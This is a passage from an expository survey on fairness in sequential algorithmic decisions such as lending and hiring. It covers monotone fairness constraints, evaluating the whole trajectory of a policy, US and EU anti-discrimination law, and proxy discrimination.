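The definition also makes learning harder because a bank that finds a standard too lenient cannot tighten it. Salem and colleagues therefore start from the least favourable decision and move toward the best one, comparing losses at two nearby decisions to estimate how far they can safely move. For two groups, the institution's total extra loss over T rounds grows roughly with √T, which is the best possible rate even without the fairness requirement. For more groups, the total extra loss of their simpler method grows roughly with T^(2/3). In both cases the average extra loss per round shrinks toward zero.

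The institution therefore loses little in the long run, but the first people get the worst terms. A shop using this method would start with its highest price and only lower it, so no customer would pay more than an earlier one, but the earliest customers would pay the most.

The results also assume that the costs behind the decisions stay the same. In a recession, a bank may have to tighten its standards to avoid loans that harm borrowers, but doing so would violate the strict definition. Salem and colleagues suggest allowing small reversals, or allowing larger differences as more time passes between two decisions.

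### Judging the whole path

Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks argue in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* that we should judge the whole *trajectory*, the path a society takes under a series of decisions. A path can be unjust even if it ends well, and its value is not simply the sum of how good each moment is. They propose assessing trajectories in three respects.

The *temporal dynamics* of a path include its speed and the injustices along the way. Suppose one plan reduces a gap between groups from 20 points in the first year to 12 in the second and 5 from then on. Another starts at the same gap and reduces it by one point a year until it disappears. The sum of the yearly gaps is lower under the fast plan until year 38, when the slow plan's total becomes lower. But most of the people who live through the first 20 years will not be those who gain after year 38, so the totals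 cannot settle which plan is better. Fazelpour and colleagues give no general formula for weighing harm to present people against benefits to future ones, and on Erman and colleagues' view, feasibility cannot settle that question either. Fazelpour and colleagues add that some early burdens produce knowledge, as in a clinical trial, and that this knowledge counts in a path's favour.

The *robustness* of a path is how well it works when the world differs from what the planner expected. In a simulation by Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton, only some employers follow a version of demographic parity. The share of the full-compliance benefit that the disadvantaged group gets can be much smaller than the share of employers who comply. A plan that reliably reaches a fairly good state may be better than one that reaches the ideal state only if everyone cooperates.

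The third respect is *representation*, the choice of what to include in the model of the path. This is partly a moral choice. For example, measuring only average scores in Jabbari and Wang's model leaves the borrowers who default out of the fairness calculation. Fazelpour and colleagues recommend involving people with different perspectives, who may notice what a model leaves out.

The philosopher Jon Elster argues instead that, because prediction is difficult, institutions should remove known sources of bias from their procedures and accept the results. Fazelpour and colleagues reply that even a good procedure sometimes has to be overruled, and that nobody can decide when without judging outcomes.

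The applicants from A whom parity displaces in the first round of Paaßen and colleagues' example have a serious complaint. They could say that they did not create the gap and will not be there to benefit when it closes. The applicants from B whom the top-50 rule would exclude could say the same, and there are more of them. The complaints differ in that parity refuses someone from A because of their group, while the top-50 rule refuses someone from B because of a low score, which the institution's earlier refusals helped to produce.

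The institution can sometimes take on part of the burden. With 58 places instead of 50 in the first round, it could accept 19.4% of each group, including everyone from A in the original top 50. A university may not have the extra places. A bank can more easily make extra loans, but some of the extra borrowers may default, and the burden then falls on them.

### Legal limits on treating groups differently

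American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids both in employment. Since 1991 it has also forbidden different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests, which rules out the simplest way to equalize hiring rates. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits. Hu and Zhang cite it as a reason to constrain every decision, not just the long-run result.

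An employer cannot easily avoid disparate impact by changing results afterwards. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion test because white candidates had done better. The city lacked the strong evidence it needed that using the results would have exposed it to disparate-impact liability.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at two universities. It reasoned that places are limited, so an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others, and that the programmes had no logical end point. This reasoning is especially unfavourable to policies that must treat groups differently forever, though the case did not concern lenders.

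Federal enforcement against disparate impact weakened in 2025. An executive order in April told agencies to give it low priority. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from its credit rules, and to stop for-profit lenders from using race or sex in special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money. Title VII's ban on disparate impact is statutory, so an executive order cannot repeal it, and workers can still sue. But in 2026 an American lender faces less risk of federal enforcement for a group-blind rule that widens a gap than for a group-specific rule that narrows one.

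European Union law leaves more room for *positive action*, meaning measures that favour an underrepresented group. A 2022 directive set a target for large listed companies of 40% of the underrepresented sex among non-executive directors, or 33% among all directors, by June 2026. Companies below the target must normally choose the candidate of the underrepresented sex when two candidates are equally qualified. But in *Abrahamsson* (2000), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave automatic preference to less qualified candidates. The parity rule in Paaßen and colleagues' first round resembles the Swedish rule more than a tie-break, because it selects some people ahead of others with higher scores.

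The proposals for sequences differ in how much they depend on treating groups differently:

| Proposal | What depends on group membership | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Somerstep and colleagues | The weight of each feature | Permanently, if the groups' costs of improvement differ |
| Penn and Patty | Acceptance probabilities and stakes | As long as the groups' costs differ |
| Canetti and colleagues | The chance of deferral | As long as the groups' score profiles differ |
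| Hu and Chen | Hiring cut-offs in the temporary labour market | Until the groups' reputations are equal |
| Hu and colleagues | Corrections to individual decisions, and possibly the policy itself | Every round |
| Gumucio and Zhang | Possibly the help people get, but not the decision rule | Until the plans end |
| Jabbari and Wang's investment policy | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Reform outside the algorithm, as in Sahlgren and Green | Nothing in the decision rule | Not applicable |

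Some methods use group membership during training to equalize acceptance rates but leave it out of the finished rule. This does not necessarily solve the legal problem. Fazelpour and colleagues point out that such a rule can equalize the rates only by using *proxies*, features that correlate with group membership, and that the doctrine of disparate treatment also forbids intentional discrimination through proxies.

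In tests by Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley on computer science admissions, the trained rules favoured applicants to subfields with more women. This hurt women who applied to male-dominated subfields, although the method was supposed to help women. It also gave applicants of both sexes a reason to misreport the subfield they preferred, and if enough of them did so, the rule would no longer equalize admissions.
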